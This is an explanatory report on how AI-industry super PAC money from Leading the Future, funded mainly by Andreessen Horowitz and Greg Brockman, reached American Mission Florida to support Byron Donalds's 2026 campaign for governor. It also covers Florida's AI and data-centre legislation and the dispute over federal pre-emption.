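# American Mission Florida and AI industry money in Byron Donalds's campaign for governor

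## Background: the Florida governor's race and the dispute over AI law

American Mission Florida is a political committee that paid for television advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, in the 2026 election for governor of Florida. Its chair is Bill Furst, the property appraiser of Sarasota County. In March 2026 the committee received $3 million from Leading the Future, a national group that favours light regulation of artificial intelligence. Leading the Future gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife. Donalds won the election on 3 November and takes office on 5 January 2027.

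The AI industry's money arrived while Florida Republicans were arguing over whether the state should write its own AI laws. Ron DeSantis, the outgoing governor, wanted state laws, but President Donald Trump and the speaker of the Florida House of Representatives wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

### The candidates

Term limits kept DeSantis from running again. Trump endorsed Donalds early, and by February 2026 Donalds had raised $50 million and was the presumed front-runner, according to *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million*, an NBC News report copied on the mirror site NBC News Clone. Three other Republicans ran serious campaigns: Jay Collins, DeSantis's lieutenant governor; Paul Renner, a former speaker of the state House; and James Fishback, an investor. DeSantis backed Donalds only after the August primary, according to *Byron Donalds’ Florida Transition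 Team Picks Ahead of Governor Inauguration* (Commander, 2026). The Democrats nominated David Jolly, a former congressman who had once been a Republican, and he lost to Donalds by about a point.

According to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (August 2026), the next governor would have to choose between taking up DeSantis's cause and siding with Trump's light national standard.

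### What a governor can do about AI

A Florida governor can propose a law but needs a legislator to file it. The governor may sign or veto a bill that both chambers have passed, and the legislature can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The governor can also call the legislature into special session but cannot make it vote on anything. *Gov. DeSantis renews messaging on special session before he leaves office* (Waagmeester, 2026) reported that DeSantis was still reminding lawmakers of that power in late November 2026, after their leaders had shown little interest in returning to write laws on a newly passed constitutional amendment.

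A governor has influence over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, but often not the final decision, because cities and counties control land use. State officials can still press local governments in public. After the Fort Meade City Commission approved an agreement in April for a centre of 4.4 million square feet, DeSantis's commerce secretary, Alex Kelly, called the project "fundamentally flawed".

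A governor may take office after a city has already approved land for a data centre, as in Auburndale, in Polk County. A developer there wants to turn two warehouses into a data centre that would draw about 350 megawatts at first and perhaps 700 later. In 2023, the city approved the land for uses that include data centres. *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026) reports the view of Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, that Donalds could speak against the project, but that the owners might sue if local or state officials tried to stop it. Jewett thought opponents might be able to challenge the project through the permits it still needs.

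### The AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis's main proposal was the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, Senate Bill 482, which Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, sponsored. According to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the version that the Senate passed would have done the following:

- required a parent's consent before a minor could open an account with a companion chatbot (a program that imitates a friend or confidant), and given the parent controls over the account
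- required chatbot operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least once an hour, that they were not talking to a human
- required companion platforms to take reasonable measures against producing material harmful to minors
- barred AI companies from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless it was deidentified or federal law allowed it
- barred commercial use of an AI-generated likeness of a person without that person's consent
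- limited government contracts for AI with companies tied to foreign countries of concern
- kept AI teaching tools from pupils below sixth grade, with exceptions for supervised use, translation and disability, and let parents of older pupils opt out

These are mostly consumer and child-protection rules. The Senate's summary lists no duties for developers of the most advanced models, who are the subject of the AI safety laws in California and New York. Enforcement would have required few new staff. The state's Department of Legal Affairs asked for $987,062 to hire four lawyers and two financial investigators, The Capitolist reported.

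The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill 18–0 on 18 February 2026, and the full Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March, according to the Florida Senate's record of the bill. The House received it the next day but never voted on it, and it died when the regular session ended on 13 March.

House Speaker Daniel Perez was the obstacle to the bill. In November 2025 he had told House subcommittees to spend a week on AI's benefits and harms, according to WFSU's *The Florida House will take a deep dive into artificial intelligence* (2025). But he held that regulation belonged to the federal government, and in March 2026 he told reporters that the bill would not come up and that the House shared the White House's view, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

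The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported in February that the White House had also contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. A source told NBC News that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Taylor Budowich, a former administration official, had told state officials they opposed it too. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI* quoted a White House official as saying the White House "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections". It is hard to judge whether the pressure changed anything, because *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a source close to the House leadership who said Perez already opposed the bill.

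The AI industry and some free-market groups opposed DeSantis's package. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026), a tribute to Perez, called the bill "troublingly broad and vague". *AI Governance*, a review of the session from Florida State University's College of Law, raises the practical question of how a platform would check a user's age without collecting still more private data. Legislators had not answered it when the session closed.

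DeSantis tried again, calling a special session for 28 April and putting AI on the agenda beside redistricting and a medical bill. On the first day, the Senate passed the same measure, now numbered SB 2-D, by 37–1. The only vote against came from Erin Grall, a Republican who thought the bill too weak and its parental opt-out "permissive" (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez again declined to take it up, this time saying that no House member had filed a version. DeSantis called this "typical political shenanigans".

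Leading the Future had endorsed Perez the week before, more than a month after the bill's first defeat. The endorsement therefore cannot explain his original refusal, but it shows that the group approved of the speaker's approach.

Perez had told the House that the state would have to act if Congress failed to, which the Miami Herald took as a signal that the next speaker would deal with the issue. Sam Garrison succeeded Perez in November. In a first speech as speaker on 17 November, Garrison urged members to treat AI as urgent and announced a committee on advanced technology and digital security, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). Donalds will therefore face a House less inclined to wait for the federal government than the one that stopped DeSantis.

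### The 2026 data-centre law

The other half of DeSantis's programme did pass. Senate Bill 484, which the governor signed on 7 May 2026, is meant to keep the cost of serving large data centres off other customers' electricity bills. Senator Bryan Avila, who later became Donalds's running mate, sponsored the bill.

The law covers customers that expect a monthly peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. Utilities had until 1 October to file new tariffs (published rates and terms of service) under which these customers pay the full cost of serving them, including the cost of connecting them and of any extra generation and transmission. The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026) reports that a project seeking 100,000 gallons of water a day or more must give detailed information about its sources, cooling losses and conservation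 plans. That threshold is high compared with the expected use at the Fort Meade centre, up to 50,000 gallons a day, and at the Auburndale centre, fewer than 5,000.

Under the law, local governments keep their power to refuse a data centre, but they may also sign non-disclosure agreements that hide a proposal from the public for up to 12 months. DeSantis has called the law both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step", according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). Business lobbyists complained that it singled out data centres for permits that other large industrial users do not need.

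The House rewrote the data center bill after talks with the White House, and the Senate accepted the new text at the end of the session, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). The final votes were 31–6 in the Senate and 92–16 in the House. The bill probably survived partly because it dealt with electricity rates and zoning, which states ordinarily regulate, and because Trump had just announced a plan to hold down the energy costs of AI. A state law on chatbots, by contrast, raised the disputed question of who should regulate AI.

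### Pre-emption, and why Trump and DeSantis disagreed

Pre-emption means that a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute, but it had not done so for AI by the end of November 2026, and the administration had been trying other means.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither a president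 nor an agency has the power to override state AI laws.

The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would confuse companies, slow the industry in its race with other countries and let the biggest states set policy for everyone. DeSantis accepted that Congress could, in theory, pre-empt the states, but objected that it had offered no rules of its own and "just wanted to block states from doing anything for 10 years", which he called an "AI amnesty". He repeated the charge in June, when the White House and its allies in Congress were looking for a way to revive pre-emption. The disagreement was therefore less about the federal government's ultimate authority than about what should happen until it acted. One Republican operative told the Washington Examiner that DeSantis was really preparing to run for president in 2028, which DeSantis's allies denied.

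In the December order, the White House hinted that it might spare state laws protecting children, but it later opposed a Utah bill on transparency and child safety, as the law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in protest. DeSantis's bill included parental controls, but it could not count on being spared either.

The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would still allow laws protecting minors. In November Trahan called instead for a "floor" that would let stricter state laws stand. Most of the AI Bill of Rights would seem to fall outside the FRONTIER Act's ban.

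### Super PACs, political committees and dark money

Three kinds of political group are involved. A super PAC, such as Leading the Future, is a federal committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A Florida political committee registers with the state, may take contributions of any size and can pay for advertisements about state candidates, as American Mission Florida did. A dark-money group, such as Public First Action, is a non-profit that spends on politics without having to name its donors. Public First Action has backing from the AI company Anthropic and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

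On 4 March 2026 the super PAC Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, and soon afterwards about $63,000 went to WFLA, a Tampa television station, for 15-second advertisements supporting Donalds, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026). Readers can trace that payment through public filings to the super PAC and then to its donors. If a dark-money group had given the $3 million, the filings could have shown only the group's name, not its donors.

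The transfer took place on the day the Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights. The House had been delaying DeSantis's AI bills since at least February, when Leading the Future announced its plan to spend $5 million supporting Donalds, so the timing is less suspicious than it may seem.

### Chronology

- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
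- 22 December 2025: SB 482, the AI Bill of Rights, enters the Florida Senate, by the date that the bill tracker FastDemocracy gives.
- February 2026: Leading the Future announces its support for Donalds. American Mission Florida registers with the state.
- 4 March 2026: The Senate passes SB 482. Leading the Future gives American Mission Florida $3 million.
- 13 March 2026: SB 482 dies in the House.
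- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a framework asking Congress for a single national standard.
- 28 April 2026: The Senate passes the bill again in special session, and Perez refuses to take it up.
- 7 May 2026: DeSantis signs the data-centre law.
- Mid-July 2026: Public First Action begins spending in support of Donalds.
- 18 August 2026: Donalds wins the Republican primary and Jolly the Democratic one.
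- 3 November 2026: Donalds defeats Jolly.
- 17 November 2026: The new legislature convenes, with Garrison as House speaker.
- 5 January 2027: Donalds is due to take office in Tallahassee.

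## Where the $3 million came from

Just before it paid American Mission Florida on 4 March 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future had about $54.3 million in the bank. Apart from bank interest and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity, everything it had raised came from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg and Anna Brockman. Federal filings show how much each donor gave and how much went to American Mission Florida, but Leading the Future pooled its money, so nobody can say whose donations paid for the transfer.

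### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Leading the Future registered on 15 August 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects reports on money in federal elections. In its launch announcement, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" and the people who support them. From the start, it planned to operate state as well as federal super PACs, with non-profit groups to develop policy and score legislators' records. It would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand across the country during 2026.

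Two political consultants, one from each party, run the group. Zac Moffatt, once a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, heads the Republican firm Targeted Victory. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats.

Moffatt and Vlasto say they support candidates who favour "a national regulatory framework on AI", a phrase the news site NOTUS called an industry euphemism for pre-emption. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the US House passed in 2025 and the Senate removed.

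The lead super PAC buys no election advertisements itself. It funds American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. In a complaint to the FEC in May, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) pointed out that the two groups' mission statements are virtually identical apart from the party. It accused both of breaking federal law by sending almost all their payments through newly formed companies, which hid the firms that did the work. The complaint was against those two federal committees and their treasurers, not American Mission Florida.

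The network also includes Build American AI, a dark-money group, and Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centres. Building the Future began running advertisements only in mid-October 2026.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of the network's finances, puts the federal super PACs' spending at $37.6 million across 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans and 28 per cent supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went on opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and who lost his congressional primary. Donalds's race was one of the network's larger commitments. Only Bores and Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, drew more than the $3 million it sent to Florida.

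### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied much of its design from Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to spend on the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto also worked as a Fairshake spokesman and media strategist.

The model works with only a few donors who have a large stake in how the government regulates their industry. They fund one lead committee, which passes the money to separate committees for each party. The network can then support friendly candidates on both sides and spend heavily against a few critics. In 2024 Fairshake helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. The campaign against Bores followed the same pattern, but in Florida the network spent its money supporting a front-runner.

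Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also describes AI donors as closely following the crypto industry. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms, including Anthropic's money for the opposing side.

### The donors

Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, filed two FEC reports that cover every contribution it received before the Florida transfer. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists $50.1 million in contributions, and its report for the next quarter lists another $25 million. Two other backers gave directly to the affiliates: Ron Conway, an early-stage technology investor, and a company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software firm Palantir.

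| Date | Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big |
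| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | American Mission |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |

Andreessen Horowitz therefore supplied two-thirds of the lead super PAC's contributions, and the Brockmans supplied one-third. Conway's and Lonsdale's money went directly to the federal affiliates and was never in the account that paid American Mission Florida.

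For each $25 million gift from Andreessen Horowitz, the filings list the firm as the contributor and then attribute half to each of its co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint counts this money twice, listing $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder, which is how its list of donors reaches $125 million.

The super PAC seems to have received no large gift after February. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, put its receipts through 30 June at $75.8 million, a small increase since March that interest could explain. Citation Needed's tally, which runs into the autumn, still shows $75.1 million in contributions.

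### Why the network claimed $140 million

In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The lead super PAC's filings showed $75.1 million in contributions, or $75.5 million with interest. Adding Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts brings outside contributions to $75.85 million, which leaves at least $64 million of the announced total unexplained.

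Some of the difference may be money that went to Build American AI, the network's dark-money group. A person familiar with the group's plans said it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The super PAC's 2025 filing lists only one payment to the group, of $500,000 on 9 October. If the group carried out that plan, most of the money must have come from elsewhere.

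The network probably also counted money that had been promised but not yet received. In January it said that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. If all $125 million had arrived, the network would already have spent $55 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the super PACs had raised $50.8 million and still had $49.6 million, so Build American AI would have had to spend more than $50 million in a few months to account for the rest.

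The April announcement supports the same conclusion. The claimed total had risen by about $15 million since January, but Andreessen Horowitz alone had given $25 million in that time, so the January figure probably already included some of that gift. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes Leading the Future, also said it was unclear whether the February money was new or part of an earlier commitment.

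Leading the Future had also said that the Brockmans would give a second $25 million in early 2026. If the $140 million included that promise, about $39 million remains, and public filings cannot show how much of it was in non-profit accounts and how much was other pledges. The $100 million the group announced at its launch was also "committed" money that it had not yet received. Andreessen Horowitz's eventual $50 million and the $50 million expected from the Brockmans would have made up the whole sum.

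### The first quarter of 2026

The payment to Florida appears in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March, which gives these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on 1 January | $39,271,171.77 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 11 February | +$25,000,000.00 |
| Bank interest | +$225,222.23 |
| To American Mission, 24 February | −$5,000,000.00 |
| To Think Big, 24 February | −$5,000,000.00 |
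| To American Mission Florida, 4 March | −$3,000,000.00 |
| Running costs | −$351,523.72 |
| Cash on 31 March | $51,144,870.28 |

The super PAC took in $25.2 million and paid out $13.4 million, so it ended the quarter with about $12 million more than it started with, even after the Florida payment. Andreessen Horowitz was the only contributor. The running costs were for lawyers, insurance and consultants, and included about $279,000 paid to Prusik Partners LLC. The Tech Oversight Project argues that paying through Prusik hides which consultants work for the group.

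### How much of the $3 million was Brockman's?

When several people pay into one account, identifying the source of a payment from it requires a rule for matching withdrawals with deposits. Three common rules give different results.

Under a proportional split, each payment out contains every donor's money in proportion to what they gave. The Brockmans had given $25 million of the $75.1 million in contributions, or 33.3 per cent, so their part of the $3 million is just under $1 million. A stricter version also accounts for earlier spending. The Brockmans had supplied almost half of the money raised in 2025, so almost half of that year's spending is deducted from their gifts. That left about $19.5 million of their $25 million when Andreessen Horowitz's second gift arrived. This was about 30 per cent of the balance after that gift, so their part of the Florida payment is about $0.9 million.

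Under a **first-in, first-out** rule, the oldest money leaves first. The super PAC received $25.1 million in August 2025, before the Brockmans gave anything. It spent $11.04 million by the end of the year and another $10.17 million between 1 January and 3 March, a total of $21.21 million. That left $3.89 million of the August money, enough to cover the whole transfer, so under this rule none of the transfer came from the Brockmans.

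Under **last in, first out**, the newest money is spent first. Andreessen Horowitz's gift of 11 February was the most recent contribution, and about $14.9 million of it remained after the payments to American Mission and Think Big and some running costs. The $3 million came from that remainder and a little bank interest, and again none came from the Brockmans.

| Rule | From the Brockmans | From Andreessen Horowitz |
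|---|---|---|
| Proportional, by all gifts | About $1.0 million | About $2.0 million |
| Proportional, by running balance | About $0.9 million | About $2.1 million |
| First in, first out | Nothing | $3 million |
| Last in, first out | Nothing | About $2.9 million, the rest being interest |

Greg Brockman gave only half of the couple's money. The proportional rules therefore put the OpenAI co-founder's own part at between $450,000 and $500,000.

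The zeros are less decisive than they look because they depend on small differences in timing. If the Brockmans had given just over three weeks earlier, before Andreessen Horowitz, the first-in-first-out rule would have attributed the entire $3 million to them. If Leading the Future had sent its full $5 million pledge on 4 March, the same rule would have attributed about $1.1 million of that to the Brockmans. The filings don't tie the Florida payment to a particular donor, so there is no reason to treat any of these results as the true one.

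The super PAC could have made the $3 million payment if either the Brockmans or Andreessen Horowitz had not given. With the same spending, it would have had about $29 million on 4 March without the Brockmans' gifts, or about $4 million without Andreessen Horowitz's two gifts. However, the group might have planned its spending differently without one of these donors.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped to fund the super PAC that paid American Mission Florida, but the filings cannot prove that any particular sum of his money reached Florida. The case for naming Andreessen Horowitz as a source is stronger, because every rule attributes at least two-thirds of the money to the firm.

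### Whether OpenAI gave anything

Neither filing lists a contribution from OpenAI. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and Greg Brockman's job appears only because the FEC asks for donors' employers. Citation Needed groups gifts by company and lists $25 million next to an "AI company", but that sum matches the couple's personal gifts.

OpenAI said in June that the company itself had not donated, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. No public filing could confirm this for Build American AI, but no reporting on the network has identified a payment from OpenAI to the group.

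OpenAI went further in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, saying that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputed the company's account of its distance from the group.

Much of the dispute is about how Leading the Future began. The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, a page that takes its text from Wikipedia, says that Chris Lehane of OpenAI and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz held talks before the launch. This is weak evidence, and talks would not show that OpenAI paid for anything, but they would make it harder to regard the group as only Greg Brockman's private interest. The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating the super PAC.

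### Brockman's decision not to give more

Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would come in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not arrive in that quarter or the next. The Times reported on 30 September that the couple had backed out of the donation. Other outlets followed on 1 October, with articles including *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans' representative and Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times.

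Greg Brockman had written to OpenAI's staff months earlier, in June, ten days after the company's statement. He said in the internal message that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time", which left room for a later gift. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes more of the message, in which Brockman also wrote that he had been thinking about how to "turn the ship".

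Brockman cited the effect on OpenAI and its employees as his reason, not a change of mind about AI regulation. However, he had said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, The Wall Street Journal reported.

Employees had been objecting for some time. Some saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and in May they pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits employees with the reversal. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter AI safety rules, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

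The order of events supports the view that pressure inside the company mattered. Brockman announced his decision to staff in June, before the other signs of opposition appeared. Gifts of more than $215,000 from seven OpenAI employees to Guardrails Alliance became public only in July, and in September about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money. These events may have made it harder for Brockman to reconsider, but they cannot explain his decision.

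Leading the Future had enough money for Florida without the missing gift. It had $51.1 million at the end of March. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, it still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending another $20 million to American Mission and Think Big. The June balance was more than six times the full $5 million it had pledged to spend supporting Donalds.

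## How American Mission Florida was set up and what it bought

American Mission Florida registered with the state in February 2026, the same month NBC News reported Leading the Future's $5 million pledge. The committee received the $3 million on 4 March, then reportedly spent about $2 million on advertisements by the end of the month. Its money went through a company that has no website and lists a Nevada mail centre as its address.

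### Bill Furst, the chair

Bill Furst has been the property appraiser of Sarasota County since 2009. The office values property and keeps the county's tax rolls. According to Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026), nothing in Furst's ethics disclosure forms pointed to close ties with the AI industry. American Mission Florida appeared to be the only political committee Furst chaired, and Furst was not a major donor or known to be closely involved in campaigns. Neither Furst nor Leading the Future responded when the news site tried to contact them.

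Furst's reason for taking part is therefore unknown. A Jacksonville Today article in July named Furst as the chair again but offered no explanation.

The committee does not seem to have been paying Furst. Lawyers at the Campaign Legal Center searched Florida's campaign finance database on 30 April and found that the committee had paid only a bank and one company, Summit Ridge Media Group (*Complaint* against American Mission and Think Big, 2026).

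Section 106.07 of the Florida Statutes requires a committee's chair and treasurer to both certify that each financial report is correct. A chair who certifies a report they know is false commits a misdemeanour. The law does not require the chair to raise money, choose advertisements or plan strategy, so the title does not show how much of the committee's work Furst did.

### The address

When Leading the Future reported its payment, it gave the committee's address as 2241 North Monroe Street, number 1221, Tallahassee. Suncoast Searchlight found that the address on the committee's registration papers was a Staples, a shop that sells office supplies. Number 1221 is probably a rented mailbox there, since one shop would hardly have a unit with that number. The rest of the network uses similar addresses:

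| Organisation | Address in its filings or its payers' filings |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 675 S Green Valley Parkway, number 1333, Henderson, Nevada |
| American Mission | 1540 W Sunset Road, Suite 100, PMB 2001, Henderson, Nevada |
| Think Big | 3495 Lakeside Drive, number 1209, Reno, Nevada |
| Summit Ridge Media Group | 5150 Mae Anne Avenue, Suite 405, PMB 1141, Reno, Nevada |
| American Mission Florida | 2241 North Monroe Street, number 1221, Tallahassee, Florida |

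"PMB" stands for private mailbox. The Campaign Legal Center matched Summit Ridge's address to a business called the Ridgeview Mail Center.

A committee with no office still needs somewhere to receive post, so a mailbox is not suspicious in itself. The state records on 30 April showed no payments for rent, salaries, lawyers or accountants, and none to Staples. Somebody else was probably paying for the committee's bookkeeping, and for its mailbox if it had one, but the address does not show who.

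### How the filings record the $3 million

Leading the Future's FEC report for January to March lists the payment on its last page, with the purpose "Contribution - non-federal committee", meaning a committee registered with a state instead of the FEC. The report puts the payment under "other disbursements", a category that includes donations outside federal elections. It lists the $5 million payments to American Mission and Think Big in a different category, for federal candidates and political committees, and gives an FEC identification number for each, which the Florida committee does not have.

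Tracing the money requires both federal and state records, because American Mission and Think Big file their own reports with the FEC, while American Mission Florida reports to the Florida Division of Elections. The Campaign Legal Center found on 30 April that the state's records named Leading the Future as the committee's only contributor. Suncoast Searchlight had reported two weeks earlier that the $3 million was the committee's only funding, so the federal and state accounts agree.

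The Florida committee was weeks old and had one candidate to support. It received 23 per cent of the money that Axios counted as going to affiliated groups that quarter.

### Florida's rules on gifts, reports and coordination

Section 106.08 of the Florida Statutes limits contributions to a candidate for governor to $3,000 per election, counting the primary and the general election separately. The limit applies to contributions from people, companies and committees, but there is no such limit on contributions to a political committee. Leading the Future's payment was a thousand times the $3,000 it could have given Donalds's campaign for the primary.

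The $3,000 limit also prevented American Mission Florida from passing the money on to the campaign. Suncoast Searchlight wrote at the start of its article that Furst's committee had moved millions of dollars to Donalds's candidacy, but state records on 30 April showed no payment to the campaign. The committee instead bought advertisements supporting Donalds.

Florida candidates often raise money through their own political committees. A gift to one of these would have let the candidate decide how to spend the money. By funding a separate committee, Leading the Future probably kept more control over the content and placement of the advertisements.

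That control comes with a limit on contact with the campaign. Section 106.011 defines an independent expenditure as spending that expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat and is made without coordinating with or consulting the candidate or the candidate's agents. If a committee plans such an advertisement with a campaign, the cost can count as a gift to the candidate, subject to the $3,000 limit. None of the reporting on American Mission Florida alleges that it consulted Donalds's campaign, or that Furst or Donalds broke any law.

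Committees must file reports naming their contributors and the people and companies they pay. For most of the election cycle, the reports are due ten days after each quarter ends. Committees that report to the state must file weekly from 60 days before the primary, which in 2026 meant from 19 June, and daily for a short period just before the general election. American Mission Florida's first report covering the $3 million was due on 10 April. Leading the Future filed its federal report on 15 April, six weeks after the payment.

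### Whether this was "political money laundering"

The political scientist Aubrey Jewett told Suncoast Searchlight that committees often move money among themselves to obscure which donors are supporting which candidates. Jewett called this "in some ways" a form of "political money laundering".

Calling this transfer laundering is too strong, because laundering disguises money that came from a crime, and nobody has suggested that Leading the Future's money did. The closest offence in Florida election law is making a contribution in someone else's name, which section 106.08 forbids. Leading the Future gave in its own name, and the gift appears in both its federal report and the state's records. Two days after the federal report came out, Suncoast Searchlight published its article tracing the committee's money back to Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman.

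Jewett's practical complaint is stronger. Section 106.143 requires a political advertisement to name whoever paid for it, which in this case was American Mission Florida. A viewer who wanted to know where the committee got its money had to find Leading the Future in the state database and then look up its donors in the federal one. The committee's first report was not due until 10 April, so during most of March a viewer could not have found the donor in its reports. By the due date, the committee's early advertisements on the Tampa station WFLA had finished or nearly finished their run.

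But Leading the Future had announced its support for Donalds before the advertisements began, so a well-informed viewer could have guessed the connection. Citation Needed criticizes the network more broadly for obscuring the original source of its money by passing it through several committees and the non-profit Build American AI. That criticism fits Build American AI, whose donors are not public, better than it fits the Florida committee.

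### The advertisements

The figure of about $2 million for March comes from the news site Florida Politics, which Suncoast Searchlight cited. The Tampa public radio station WUSF obtained Federal Communications Commission records showing advertisements for Donalds in television markets across the state. Jacksonville Today reported that the committee spent about as much on 30-second advertisements at WFLA as on the 15-second ones. Together they cost roughly $126,000, about 6 per cent of the March total.

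According to a Florida Politics article quoted by the Campaign Legal Center, the committee concentrated its advertising on the Tampa Bay media market and the Panhandle, the strip of northern Florida that runs west along the Gulf.

The advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and did not mention AI, according to Insurance Journal. The article attributes them to Leading the Future's "Republican super PAC". That phrase describes the federal committee, American Mission, so the article probably treats American Mission and American Mission Florida as the same group.

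The advertisements for Donalds were about Trump, but Leading the Future gave reporters a different reason for supporting him. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the same publication that Donalds "understands that Florida’s future depends on embracing American innovation".

AI-funded advertisements elsewhere also often left AI out, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. American Mission promoted a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA". Leading the Future had supplied money for both. Koltai also cited polls showing that distrust of AI crosses party lines, which would give an industry group good reason to campaign on other issues.

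An AI message might have worked for the group in Florida. A poll published in April found that 54 per cent of the state's voters, and 75 per cent of its Republicans, supported a proposed national AI framework, according to Space Coast Daily's *Florida Gubernatorial Candidate Byron Donalds Holds Commanding Lead in Republican Primary Poll*. But the poll described the framework as one that would set safety standards, so it did not measure support for the light regulation that Leading the Future wants. Trump's endorsement was a simpler message for Republican primary voters, especially in a 15-second ad.

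#### Did the advertisements work?

The same poll gives a little evidence on whether the March advertisements had any effect. Since January, Donalds's support in the primary had risen by 4 points overall, by 14 in the Tampa Bay market and by 7 in the Panhandle, the two places where the committee had concentrated its spending. The share of Republican primary voters who knew about Trump's endorsement had risen from 44 to 53 per cent.

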